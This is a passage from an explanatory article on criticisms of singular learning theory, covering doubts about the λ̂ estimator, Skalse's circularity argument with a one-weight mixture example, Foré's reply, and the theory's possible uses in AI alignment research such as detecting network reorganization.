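The same critic doubts that the estimator is close to λ. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* goes further, arguing that in most cases of interest λ̂ does not primarily reflect the geometry of a singularity. It makes exceptions for certain linear and shallow quadratic models and models with perhaps 20 weights. The clearest successes so far, in deep linear networks and the 18-weight toy model, fall roughly within these exceptions, so they do little to settle the disagreement.

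### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize. A low λ means that a particular model can represent a function easily, but the function need not be simple by any measure independent of that model. The claim that a network is biased toward functions with a low λ is therefore nearly circular.

Lau and colleagues accept this point and illustrate it with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1:

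f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

In this example, w sets the mixture of a simple function f₁ and a random lookup table f₂. The lookup table has the lower λ (1/16, against 1/2 for the simple function), so the posterior favours it when both fit equally well. The lookup table makes up at least 99% of the mixture for 56% of the values of w, while the simple function does so for only 0.13%. Lau and colleagues think the example is contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like the source code of an algorithm than like a setting that mixes two finished algorithms. They suggest that λ might track simplicity more generally in neural networks, but leave this for future research.

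In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replies that some of the disappointment comes from a gap between what people want from SLT and what it currently offers, and that the criticism could have stated this gap at the start. He adds that the alternative Skalse proposes also studies singular models and could count as part of SLT. This defends the research programme but does not provide the missing explanation. The defender in the later forum dispute also agrees that SLT does not explain why networks trained by SGD generalize. The defender sees SLT as a framework in which very large Bayesian models need not generalize badly, and expects the posterior to turn out to govern much of what SGD does.

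### Why alignment researchers care

Two networks can have the same low training loss and pass the same safety tests, yet behave differently in new situations. Alignment researchers want to know which one training is likely to produce. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares the present situation to the early days of steam power, when engineers needed a science of engines to prevent disasters. Hoogland hopes singular learning theory can help researchers interpret trained models and choose data that produce the intended behaviour.

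Some of these uses depend more than others on the disputed parts of the theory. An auditor could use a sudden change in λ̂ as a sign that a network has reorganized, even if λ̂ is a poor estimate of λ. Researchers could test this method by making known changes to a network and counting how many it detects. By contrast, the argument that training will favour a safe solution because its λ is lower holds only if the estimates are accurate enough to rank the solutions, the dropped terms do not reverse the ranking, and SGD can reach the solution with the most posterior weight.
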